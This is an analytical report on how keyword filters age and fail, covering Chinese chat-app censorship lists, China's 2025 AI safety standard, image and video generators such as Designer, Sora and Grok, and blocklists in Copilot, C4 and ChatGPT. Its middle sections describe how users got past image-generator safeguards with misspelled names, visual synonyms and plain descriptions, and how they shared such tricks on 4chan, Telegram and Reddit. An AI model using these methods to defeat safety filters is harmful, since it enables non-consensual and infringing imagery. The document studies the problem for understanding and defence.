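The first and last scores count half because each borders only one interval. A perfect detector that never declined would have an AUT of 1. AlBERTo's monthly F1 scores give

(0.557/2 + 0.503 + 0.448 + 0.445 + 0.360 + 0.330/2) / 5 ≈ 0.44

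while its recall gives 0.66. AUT therefore depends on the choice of score as much as F1 itself does.

AUT is useful for comparing how well two detectors would have worked over a given period, but it doesn't measure decay. A detector whose score stays at 0.6 and one whose score falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 both have an AUT of 0.6.

*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the malware study, found that detectors could remain inconsistent over time even when researchers retrained them regularly.

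## Keyword lists in China, from chat programs to generative AI

Chinese internet companies keep their keyword lists secret, unlike SpamAssassin's developers, who publish their rules. But some of the companies' programs checked messages on the user's computer, so they needed a copy of the list there. Researchers extracted these copies and tracked how the companies changed them. The lists show what the companies wanted to catch and when they added it, but not what share of the targeted messages they caught. China now has a national standard that suggests how often AI companies should update such lists.

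### Two chat programs

TOM-Skype was the Chinese version of Skype, and Sina UC was a chat program from Sina, the company behind the microblog service Weibo. For *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues downloaded TOM-Skype's keyword lists daily from April 2011 and Sina UC's from August 2011, both until January 2013. Each program used several lists. Some blocked messages or usernames, while others only made the program send the company a copy of any message containing a listed word.

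The team collected 88 lists of between 1 and 1,421 keywords each, with 4,256 different keywords overall. Nearly a third of these concerned sex or illegal goods and services. Only 138 keywords (3.2%) appeared on the lists of both programs, so the authorities probably did not give the two companies a common list. Citizen Lab's *根据相关法律法规和政策,部分搜索结果未予显示* (2013) nevertheless suggests that some very specific shared entries came from a higher authority. For example, both programs listed "Hold a microphone to indicate liberty", an instruction to protesters in 2011, though the companies could also have copied it from the calls to protest.

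Crandall and colleagues measured how much each list had changed by calculating the Jaccard similarity of its first and last versions, which is the number of keywords in both versions divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 100 keywords with 50 in common have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. Nine of the 11 lists they compared scored 0.09 or less. The companies had cut five of those nine lists to a single keyword, so the low scores don't necessarily show rapid turnover.

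The other low scores are hard to interpret too. One TOM-Skype list scored 0.09 between April 2011 and its last update in March 2012. If the list stayed the same size, it kept about 17% of its keywords, which implies a half-life of roughly four months. But a list that grew from 60 keywords to 660 without losing any would have the same score. Sina UC's list of banned usernames scored 0.76 over 14 months, so it kept at least 76% of its original keywords. That implies a half-life of about three years or longer. Like the half-lives of SpamAssassin's rules, these figures do not measure coverage.

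### How news events changed the lists

Crandall and colleagues also compared the dates of TOM-Skype's additions with the news.

| Event | Date | Related keywords added | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train crash near Wenzhou kills 40 people | July 23, 2011 | 9 | 8 months |
| Tibetan monk Jamyang Palden sets himself on fire | March 14, 2012 | 9 | 7 days |
| Communist Party dismisses Bo Xilai as its chief in Chongqing | mid-March 2012 | 50 | under a week |
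| Senior official's son dies in a Ferrari | March 18, 2012 | 24 | 3 days |
| Japan buys disputed islands | September 11, 2012 | 11 | 9 days |
| State media report arrests of members of a banned church | December 19, 2012 | 8 | up to 1 day |

TOM-Skype added the keywords for the first four events on the same day, March 21, 2012, so the delays of three days and eight months come from a single update. The government had tried to limit coverage of the train crash from the start, but the new entries linked it to Zhang Dejiang, the vice premier in charge of transport, who had just replaced Bo in Chongqing. His promotion probably made the crash a sensitive topic again.

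TOM-Skype added few or no keywords about other important events. Before the party congress of November 2012, which chose China's new leaders, it added only four related keywords, all a year and a half early. Between March 21, 2012, and the end of January 2013, 70 more Tibetans set themselves on fire, and TOM-Skype added no keywords about them.

A new event can reduce a list's coverage even if nobody changes how they write. Suppose a list catches 800 of the 1,000 messages a month that its operator wants to block. A scandal breaks, and the operator now also wants to block 250 messages a month about it, none of which contains a listed term. Coverage drops from 80% to 64% (800/1,250). The whole loss is an initial gap in coverage of the new topic, and not the result of evasion or the euphemism treadmill.

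The lists also contain many substitute words. The additions about Bo included several versions of his name, written in different characters that sound the same or similar, and the English word "bullshitliar". The entries for the massacre around Tiananmen Square on June 4, 1989, included Roman numerals, sums and impossible dates such as "May 35th". The companies were clearly tracking substitutes as well as news, but it is unclear how many additions served each purpose.

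Some updates did not work. TOM-Skype encrypted its September 2012 keywords about the islands with a method that the program no longer used, so they could not match anything. The company added them again the next day with the same mistake, and they were still unusable in January 2013. Counting updates would therefore overstate how well the company maintained the list.

### Live-streaming apps

*Every Rose Has Its Thorn* (Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, 2015) examines keyword lists extracted from four apps on which viewers chat while watching live performances. The lists contained 17,547 different keywords, most of them from YY, the largest app. More than 7,000 were web addresses or parts of them. The team checked three of the apps for updates every hour until May 17, 2015.

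| List | Days observed | Updates | Average interval (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YY, main list | 99 | 21 | 5 days |
| YY, short list | 99 | 3 | 33 days |
| 9158, chat list | 82 | 8 | 10 days |
| Sina Show | 67 | 0 | none |
| GuaGua | app could not download updates | 0 | none |

Most updates to YY's main list responded to online scams, which resemble spam because a scammer can move to a new web address when a filter blocks the old one. Updates to the other lists more often followed political or religious news. YY added the names of Chinese Christian songs to its short list on April 23 and removed them a week later. On May 6, 9158 added the name of Zhou Yongkang, a former security chief, about a month after prosecutors charged him with corruption.

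YY also had 2,535 keywords about particular events, and over 90% of them referred to the 1989 massacre. TOM-Skype had listed 95 such keywords and Sina UC 190. The massacre had happened 26 years earlier, so most of these entries must have been additional ways of mentioning a long-banned subject. Some may have come from users evading the filter, and others from employees trying to anticipate them.

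GuaGua's list was the closest to a frozen one. All but one of its 58 keywords came from Sina UC's built-in list of around 2004. GuaGua's founders had worked at the company that became Sina UC and may have brought the list with them. GuaGua was therefore using a list about 11 years old, and none of its keywords referred to an event. Nobody measured the list's coverage, and GuaGua did not rely on it alone. A founder said in 2013 that more than 100 employees managed the app's content.

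Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016) continued the work on YY, 9158 and Sina Show and found that changes to the keyword lists often followed current events. Some keywords were names of competing apps, which suggests a business motive. By October 2016 the total had reached 19,464 different keywords, according to the Open Technology Fund, which had supported two of the researchers. That is about 1,900 more than in May 2015, which suggests that 17 months of updates added only about a tenth to already large collections, though the two totals may not be strictly comparable.

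### Weibo and private chat

Weibo is public, so a post can reach millions of people before a moderator sees it. Crandall and colleagues cite 2013 research that found Weibo deleted posts within minutes, with the help of many automated tools. Within a day of the Ferrari crash, users reported that Weibo had blocked searches for "Ferrari". TOM-Skype, a private chat program, took three days to block the word.

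The team also compared its 4,256 chat keywords with two collections of words that Weibo had blocked, and found only 330 of them (8%) in either collection. Sina owned both Weibo and Sina UC, so even one company used different lists for different services. The comparison is rough, since one collection was a snapshot from March 2012 and neither was complete.

Weibo's blocks also changed with the government's aims. In early September 2012, users reported that they could search for "Anti-Japan Protest" again, as demonstrations over the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands grew. On September 15 the authorities ordered websites to remove posts that encouraged the protests, and by September 19 Weibo had reportedly blocked "anti-Japan". A fixed list would have blocked too much for the government's purposes early in the month or too little later.

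Crandall and colleagues suggest that companies have to delete sensitive posts on public services before they spread, but may prefer to monitor private chats. Newer versions of TOM-Skype support this idea, because the company emptied the lists used to block messages and kept only those used to report them. Users of those versions no longer saw messages fail, so they had no way to learn which words were listed.

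### The standard for AI services

GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, mainly those that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, so its figures may partly reflect what large companies were already doing.

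The standard lists 31 risks and recommends a minimum number of keywords for 17 of them.

| Type of risk | Number of risks | Minimum keywords for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and security risks, including separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age | 9 | 100 | 900 |
| Not assigned to a particular risk | | | 7,500 |
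| Whole library | 17 | | 10,000 |

A company is supposed to update this keyword library at least once a week. It should also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, along with 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It is advised to update the test questions once a month.

These figures are in an appendix marked "for reference". They appeared earlier in the main text of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Under that document, a company "shall" update its keywords in a timely manner and "should" do so at least weekly. An assessor could not mark a company down overall for missing a "should", so the weekly interval was a recommendation in 2024 and still is.

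The 2025 appendix also lists the steps for assessing a service. An assessor checks that the company has some means of detecting forbidden input, such as keywords and classifiers. No step requires the assessor to count the keywords or look up when the company last changed them.

The rule for models that run on a user's own device is in the main text and is worded as mandatory. The device must check the model's output with keyword libraries or similar technology, and must update those libraries regularly when connected to a network. The rule sets no fixed interval for updates, and a phone that stays offline would keep its old list. Similarly, the oldest versions of TOM-Skype still used lists from March 2012 when newer versions were receiving keywords in December.

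### Keywords, classifiers and people

Under the standard, companies must filter all data before training on it, and the suggested methods are keywords, classifiers and manual checks. Once the service is running, they must use keywords, classifiers and other means to check what users type, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

Under the appendix, classifiers should cover all 31 risks and keyword lists should cover 17. The other 14 include defamation, invasion of privacy, copyright infringement and unreliable medical information. A keyword list would be little use against most of these, since a defamatory sentence, for example, may contain only ordinary words.

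At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of test questions must be free of all 31 risks. This test applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't pass it by adding a keyword filter. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the 5% limit discourages companies from blocking every mention of a sensitive subject.

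For training data, the assessor checks at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% must be acceptable. The assessor also runs keywords and classifiers over at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must be acceptable. If a dataset only just passed both tests, people would have rejected 4% of what they checked and software 2%. The drafters may have expected software to miss about half of what people catch, although they set the same 90% threshold for both methods when testing the model's answers.

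The manual check matters because a company could filter its data with a keyword list and then test the result with the same list. That test would find nothing, however old the list was. Only a person or an independent classifier could find the documents the list had missed.

### Why update a list every week?

The standard does not explain the weekly interval. One possible reason is that users quickly replace blocked words, but the evidence that lists decay that fast is weak. Creators on Douyin altered only about 3% of the sensitive words in their captions. A list with the roughly five-year half-life of the 2002 spam filter would lose less than 0.3% of its coverage in a week.

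New events are a better reason to update a list often. A list can miss almost every message about a scandal on the day the story breaks, and blocking those messages may matter most politically in the first few days. A model trained before the event contains no information about it, but many AI services can find the latest news by searching the web. Weekly updates would still be slow compared with Weibo's.

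The different intervals for keywords and test questions fit this explanation but don't prove it. A keyword list must include the name of each new person or place, while a question about corruption can remain a useful test for years. But substitute words could also explain the difference, since each new spelling has to be added to the keyword list without requiring a new test question.

The same interval applies to all 17 risks, although insults about someone's age or occupation surely change more slowly than political news, so it looks like a convenient routine for the whole library rather than an estimate of how fast any part of it decays. In 2015, YY was already updating its main list more than once a week. A company could also meet the recommendation by adding one irrelevant word a week.

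### What Chinese AI services do in practice

For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested the public websites of Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen between March 9 and 16, 2025. With the help of three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions and translated them into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked each service all 240 versions, five times each.

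The services could block a question before the model answered, during a web search, or after the model had started to respond. Users sometimes saw part or all of an answer before an error message replaced it. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions very consistently when they checked the input, but their output checks were much less consistent.

A keyword list would produce this pattern, because a repeated question always contains the same terms, while a model can word its answer differently each time and may or may not use a listed term. But a classifier would also usually give the same result for the same question, so consistent blocking doesn't prove that a list was used. The tests took place before the new standard was issued, though the 2024 document already recommended weekly updates. They lasted only a week, which was too short to show whether coverage was falling.

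Chinese models can also leave out sensitive information without any visible block. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1 through the company's developer interface, where refusals were rare. But the model's final answers omitted material that had appeared in its reasoning, especially on questions that mentioned the Chinese government or encouraged people to act together. An outsider who counted only blocked questions would miss these omissions. If the model avoids a subject, the service may keep suppressing it even after the keyword list is out of date.

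There is little public evidence of enforcement. Companies must file AI services that could influence public opinion with the authorities, so regulators can examine a service before its launch. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes how provincial internet regulators pass these filings to the national regulator, which publishes a list of the services it has accepted. Under TC260's 2024 document, companies could carry out the required safety assessment themselves, with the signatures of those responsible. A filing shows that a company had a system in place at the time, but gives little indication of whether anyone updated its keywords six months later.

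Ablove and colleagues mention two AI sites that the authorities reportedly ordered to close in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements. Both orders came before the standard, and neither is known to have involved an outdated keyword list. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University doubted, in a note to its translation of the standard, that China could enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

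## Blocked prompts in image and video generators

A blocklist for an image or video generator can check only the written prompt, and harmless words can produce a forbidden picture.

### Visual synonyms

OpenAI described this problem in 2022 in the system card for its image generator DALL·E 2, a document that sets out the model's risks and safeguards. It used the term "visual synonyms" for prompts about things that look like something the filter blocks, such as ketchup in place of blood. OpenAI concluded that to stop them it would need to train prompt classifiers on the images that prompts lead to as well as on explicit language. By May 2022, when early users had made more than 3 million images, it had improved its text filters, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

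Unlike a euphemism or slang term, "ketchup" keeps its ordinary meaning however many people use it to stand for blood. An operator who banned the word would also block pictures of hamburgers with ketchup. A classifier that reads only the prompt may miss the substitution too, because the words are harmless. OpenAI acknowledges in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that early versions of that model had the same weakness. The company wrote that visual synonyms "point to a weakness of input classifiers" and show the need for several layers of protection.

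Some unwanted images appeared without any attempt at evasion. OpenAI analyzed more than 100,000 requests from a trial of an early version of DALL·E 3 and found about 3,500 images of public figures, or less than 2.6%. Occasionally the model drew a public figure whom the user had not named, which a list of banned names could not prevent.

### Why a list of names misses so much

Developers train these models on huge numbers of captioned pictures. One caption for a picture of a cartoon character may give the character's name, another the title of the show, and a third only the clothes, colors and setting. The model learns to connect all of these with the same appearance, so a detailed enough description can produce the character without the name. A misspelled name often works too, because the model processes words in fragments and the misspelling may leave enough of them unchanged.

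A blocklist stops users from typing a character's name, but the model can still generate the character from a description. Users don't have to coin or learn a new word, and those who meet a refusal can reword the prompt immediately. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for a blocked character on the day the list goes live, and 900 of them type its name. The list seems to cover 90% of requests. If half of the 900 then try again with a description, the day's total is 1,450 requests, of which the list matches 900, or 62%. The list therefore misses 38% of requests on the first day instead of 10%, although the language has not changed.

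404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem* argues that a developer could stop this completely only by removing the material from the training data and retraining the model, at enormous cost. Removal also has side effects. OpenAI had found that broad filters removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so when it filtered the most explicit pictures out of DALL·E 3's training data, it loosened those filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images.

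### Microsoft Designer in January 2024

In late January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on the social network X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the anonymous forum 4chan and a channel on the messaging app Telegram, where people made such pictures with Designer, Microsoft's image generator. They misspelled Swift's name or used nicknames, and described sexual acts without explicit terms. Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* reports that 404 Media found Designer blocked a well-known actress's name but produced suggestive pictures of her when the reporters altered it slightly.

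This gap was probably there from the start, since Swift's nicknames were old and one small change to a name could defeat the filter. No earlier test exists to confirm this.

Microsoft said that it was investigating and that users who repeatedly tried to break its rules could lose access. The reported technical change was stronger text filtering of prompts, according to 404 Media as cited by SiliconANGLE (2024).

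Microsoft blocked more terms in March, after Shane Jones, one of its engineers, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about violent and sexual pictures from the company's generator. The newly blocked prompts included "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", The Decoder (2024) reported. The first two are the ordinary names of the two sides in the American abortion debate, so blocking them must also have stopped harmless requests. Users could still generate images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Microsoft told CNBC that it was continuously monitoring and adjusting its filters, according to Neowin, so Designer's list was not fixed.

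### Sora 2 and copyrighted characters

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing videos in a feed. At first, users could generate copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out. They immediately made videos of Pikachu shoplifting and of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform.

OpenAI reversed the rule within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that owners would get control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", under which Sora could show a real person only with that person's consent. He also warned in *Sora update #1* that some "edge cases" would get through and that the system would need several rounds of work. At about the same time, users noticed that Sora had begun to refuse prompts connected with titles such as "South Park", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists*.

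The new refusals also blocked legitimate requests. About a week after the launch, Sora was refusing prompts for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, which are in the public domain, and for Dracula in Paris, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. Users saw a message that the content might be too similar to third-party content.

Reworded prompts still produced what the new rule prohibited. In one of 404 Media's tests, Sora blocked a prompt with the title of a Nintendo game, but generated an accurate imitation of the game when the reporter scrambled the title. In another, it blocked a prompt that named a cartoon, but when given a description of the characters it produced what looked like a clip from the show, with recognizable voices. An altered name produced a video of a man who resembled a popular streamer, with similar hair, glasses and voice, though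 the likeness was not exact.

Scrambled letters suggest a filter that compares strings, but 404 Media says it does not know how OpenAI moderated Sora, and OpenAI did not answer its questions. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes more than a word list. The company says it checked both the prompt and the result, examining several frames of each video and a transcript of the speech.

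The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI says these checks were for things such as sexual material, terrorist propaganda and the promotion of self-harm, and a check that detects nudity won't necessarily detect a cartoon family. OpenAI may also have had a check for copyrighted characters that missed these videos, but outsiders can't tell whether the check failed or didn't exist.

Nobody can now test whether Sora's filters would have decayed, because OpenAI closed the app and website on April 26, 2026, less than seven months after the launch. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision, announced in March, to a shortage of computing power and a narrower focus, not to copyright. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the closing date for the API, which other companies' software used.

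A plan to license Disney characters for Sora ended when Sora did, according to a Hollywood Reporter story that VentureBeat cites. The license would have made requests for those characters legitimate, and any banned-word list that still contained their names would have wrongly blocked them.

### Where users share prompts

Most people use an image generator alone, but some communities share ways around the filters, much as Napster's users traded ways of renaming files. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, found that for weeks before the Swift images spread, 4chan users held daily competitions to find words that would get past the filters of Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E (Bloomberg, *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*). The pictures appeared on 4chan in early January, then moved to Telegram and later to X (The Star, *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated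 from AI challenge, report says*, 2024).

People shared the methods along with the pictures. The 4chan thread included instructions for Designer, and members of the Telegram group often shared prompts, as Neowin reports. Before the images became famous, one member had recommended a way to alter Swift's name. People in the group could therefore have known the trick while the public, and perhaps Microsoft, did not.

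Sora's users were more open about getting past its filters. Many posts on the Reddit forum r/SoraAI showed a video that had got through, along with the prompt that produced it. Such videos also appeared in Sora's own feed. In 30 seconds of scrolling, 404 Media came across many videos of dead celebrities such as Tupac Shakur and Kobe Bryant, which had become a running joke on the service. Even without the prompt, these videos showed viewers that the filter could be beaten.

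This kind of sharing could produce the sudden drops in coverage expected on public platforms. Operators can also learn from it what to fix. The person who showed 404 Media how to get around Sora's filters asked for anonymity for fear of losing access, and Microsoft changed Designer within days of 404 Media's report on the Telegram channel. It is unknown how many users learn a method from a forum and how many find it themselves. Many may never need the forum, since a plain description often works.

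### The limits on Grok

An image generator can do a lot of harm before its users need substitute words. One example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes, and the account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two separate estimates of the number of sexualized images of women, both 1.8 million or more.

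The requests to Grok were mostly blunt, and they worked. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle argues that xAI had removed Grok's safeguards or never built them. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

xAI first limited who could generate images, not which words they could use. On January 9, 2026, it restricted image generation to paying subscribers, who would be easier to identify, Fortune (2026) reported. In mid-January, X announced "technological measures" to prevent the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images of real people in places where such images are illegal, according to DW.

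When reporters at The Verge tried the new version, according to Quartz, Grok might refuse a request that named a particular garment but sometimes accepted one that described similar clothing in other words. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) also found that the measures stopped some of the obvious requests but not creative ones. A word list would produce these results, but so might a classifier that covered too narrow a range of requests, and X did not say which it had used.

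Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) came closest to repeating a test over time. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexual or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). On January 27 and 28, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical prompt the reporters gave them.

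The fall from 82% to 67% is the opposite of decay, but it may not be a real change. If Grok had stayed the same, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in ten, and Reuters could not rule out randomness. Reuters had also asked xAI for comment before the second round, which gave the company a reason to tighten its filters. Two weeks is also a short interval, and the reporters made their requests openly, without trying substitute words.

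The test also shows that refusals are hard to count. Grok failed to comply 24 times, but only seven of its responses described the request as inappropriate. In the other cases it returned nothing, a generic error message or a picture of somebody else, so an outsider could easily mistake a technical fault for a filter.

Later evidence is less direct. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports an analysis of Grok's output from mid-January, which found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of it. Finished images can't show how many requests Grok refused, however. In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Social Media Today took this to mean that Grok was still producing them, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months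 After xAI Pledge* (2026) described them as material that the site still hosted, which could date from before the limits. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the limits were circulating publicly, much like the workarounds shared in the Telegram group.

Authorities have not yet settled what xAI must do. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make the company build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). The British regulator Ofcom's inquiry was still open in mid-October (Ofcom, 2026, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*). The European Commission's inquiry was still going in the week in early December when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect.

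### Longer lists or checks on the finished picture?

Refusing prompts that contain certain keywords is the simplest and cheapest defense, and it saves the operator from paying to generate pictures that would then be deleted. The known changes to Designer in 2024 were keyword blocks. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI both extended its blocklist of public figures and added a classifier to detect them in finished images.

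OpenAI built another classifier for sexual images. It first labelled the training images according to whether a text filter had flagged the prompt, but flagged prompts produced harmless pictures often enough to make the labels unreliable. The company then corrected the labels with software that examined the images. To teach the classifier to notice small details, OpenAI also pasted sexual images over a fifth of the area of harmless ones. On 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the number detected rose from 1 to 50. On a separate test, the share of harmless images wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

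OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how many forbidden images each kind of check would have stopped in a test with 3,112 prompts written to produce such images. An automated grader decided which images broke the rules. The prompt check uses classifiers, so a plain word list would probably have done worse. In thinking mode, where the model reasons about the request before it draws, OpenAI ran the prompts more than once to collect enough forbidden images.

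| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The image check did better in both modes, by a much larger margin in thinking mode. In that mode, the model had already turned many of the hostile requests into safe pictures, so only 6.7% of its images were forbidden, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The prompts that still produced forbidden images were presumably the hardest to recognize as hostile from their wording.

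The two checks also made largely unrelated mistakes. If their failures were independent, both would have missed about 20 of the 685 forbidden images in standard mode and 56 of the 464 in thinking mode. The actual numbers were 27 and 58. A prompt that gets past the word check is therefore only slightly more likely to get past the image check too. These rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, not everyday use, and they could be too high if the grader missed the same images as the checks did.

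A classifier that checks finished images can also go out of date, because it has to learn a new face whenever someone becomes famous or a studio releases a new character. But it has to learn each face only once, whereas a word list needs an entry for every name, nickname, misspelling and description that produces that face.

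## Blocked words in the outputs of text models

People who get past an image generator's filter usually want the forbidden picture. Operators of text models also block words that hardly any user wants, such as a slur in computer code or a false accusation against a mayor. Users have little reason to try to get around such a list, so it would probably work for years and do most of its damage through false positives. Several such lists have become public through leaks, tests or embarrassing failures, but nobody has measured their coverage.

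### Words that hardly anyone wanted

In 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, labelled photographs of two Black people "gorillas". One of them, the software engineer Jacky Alciné, publicised the error, and Google removed the label. WIRED found in 2018 that searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. When the reporters Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill tested the app in 2023, it still found no gorillas.

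The block lasted because the app chose its labels from a fixed set. Once "gorilla" was removed, the app couldn't attach the word to anybody, and it had no misspelling or synonym to use instead. But people with pictures of real gorillas could no longer search for them. A text model has no fixed set of labels, so if an operator blocks "gorilla", the model can still write "silverback" or "great ape".

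Copilot, a tool from the software company GitHub, completes code as a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, decoded a list of about 1,170 blocked words that came with Copilot. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list applied to what programmers typed and to what Copilot suggested. It contained offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment.

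GitHub had stored the words as hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from each word. A hash can't be converted back into its word, but anyone can hash likely words and look for matches in the list. Like the checksums of Napster's music files, a hashed word list catches only exact matches unless the software normalises the text first.

In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a thread on GitHub's discussion forum, users complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in files containing words such as "gender" or "sex". Many programmers need these words for ordinary tasks such as naming a database column. One user worked in fashion, where age and gender are basic categories. Another suggested substitutes, such as putting "x_" in front of the word or inventing code words, even though none of the programmers wanted the offensive output the filter was meant to prevent.

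When hardly anyone wants the blocked output, most matches will be mistakes. Suppose a tool makes a million suggestions a day, of which 20 use a listed word offensively and 2,000 use one innocently. A list that catches all 2,020 blocks every offensive use, but 99% of its blocks are mistakes. Removing "gender" from the list would prevent many of these mistakes and let through almost no additional offensive suggestions.

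Nobody outside GitHub knows whether the company still uses the 2021 list. In an FAQ from early 2024, GitHub described filters that blocked offensive language in prompts and avoided suggestions "in sensitive contexts", and promised more intelligent detection. GitHub's *Application card*, its current description of Copilot's inline suggestions, mentions content filters for offensive material and insecure code but doesn't explain how they work. The complaints about "gender" could come from a surviving word list or from a classifier that treats the subject as sensitive.

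### A word list for training data

Developers have also used word lists to filter the text they train models on. In 2019, Google assembled C4, a large collection of web pages for training a language model, and left out every page that contained a word from a public list of about 400 obscenities.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the list had removed. They grouped a sample of 100,000 excluded pages by topic, and only 31% of the pages fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science or law. They also used software to estimate each page's dialect of English. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It had also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

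A false positive in training data is harder to notice than one in a chat, because no user sees an error message. DeepMind avoided word lists when it collected data for Gopher, a language model it described later in 2021. It used Google's SafeSearch filter for explicit material instead, citing the finding about minority groups. But China's 2025 standard still includes keywords as one way to filter training data.

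### Names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, then erase the text and replace it with a message that it was "unable to produce a response", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Users soon found other names with the same effect. 404 Media reported that including one of these names anywhere in a prompt stopped the chat, even in the middle of a conversation.

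Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes these halts to a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before the user received it. Developers who used the same models through OpenAI's API had no trouble with the names, so the block was part of the ChatGPT service and the models themselves could still write the names.

The filter probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had claimed that Hood was among those found guilty in a bribery case, when he had actually reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023). Hood threatened to sue for defamation. According to Ars Technica, the dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that a Techdirt reader noticed the block about a month after the threat, which supports an early date.

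The table shows how long each name is known to have been on the list. OpenAI has explained only Mayer's entry, and outsiders inferred the reasons for the others.

| Name | Likely reason | Reports of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, mayor | Threatened to sue over the bribery claim | About May 2023 to December 2024 |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote in 2023 about an invented harassment claim | Late 2023 or earlier to April 2025 |
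| Guido Scorza, data protection expert | Wrote about having his data deleted under EU law | December 2024 |
| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | None known | December 2024 |
| David Faber, news anchor | None known | December 2024 |
| Ted Rall, cartoonist | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had libelled him | 2025 |
| David Mayer | A tool flagged the name by mistake | Late November to early December 2024 |

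The dates for Turley come from his *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) and from the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025). Turley wrote that his name had caused errors for more than a year and that OpenAI had never contacted him. The group found the name still blocked the following April. The entry for Rall is based on his own account in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*.

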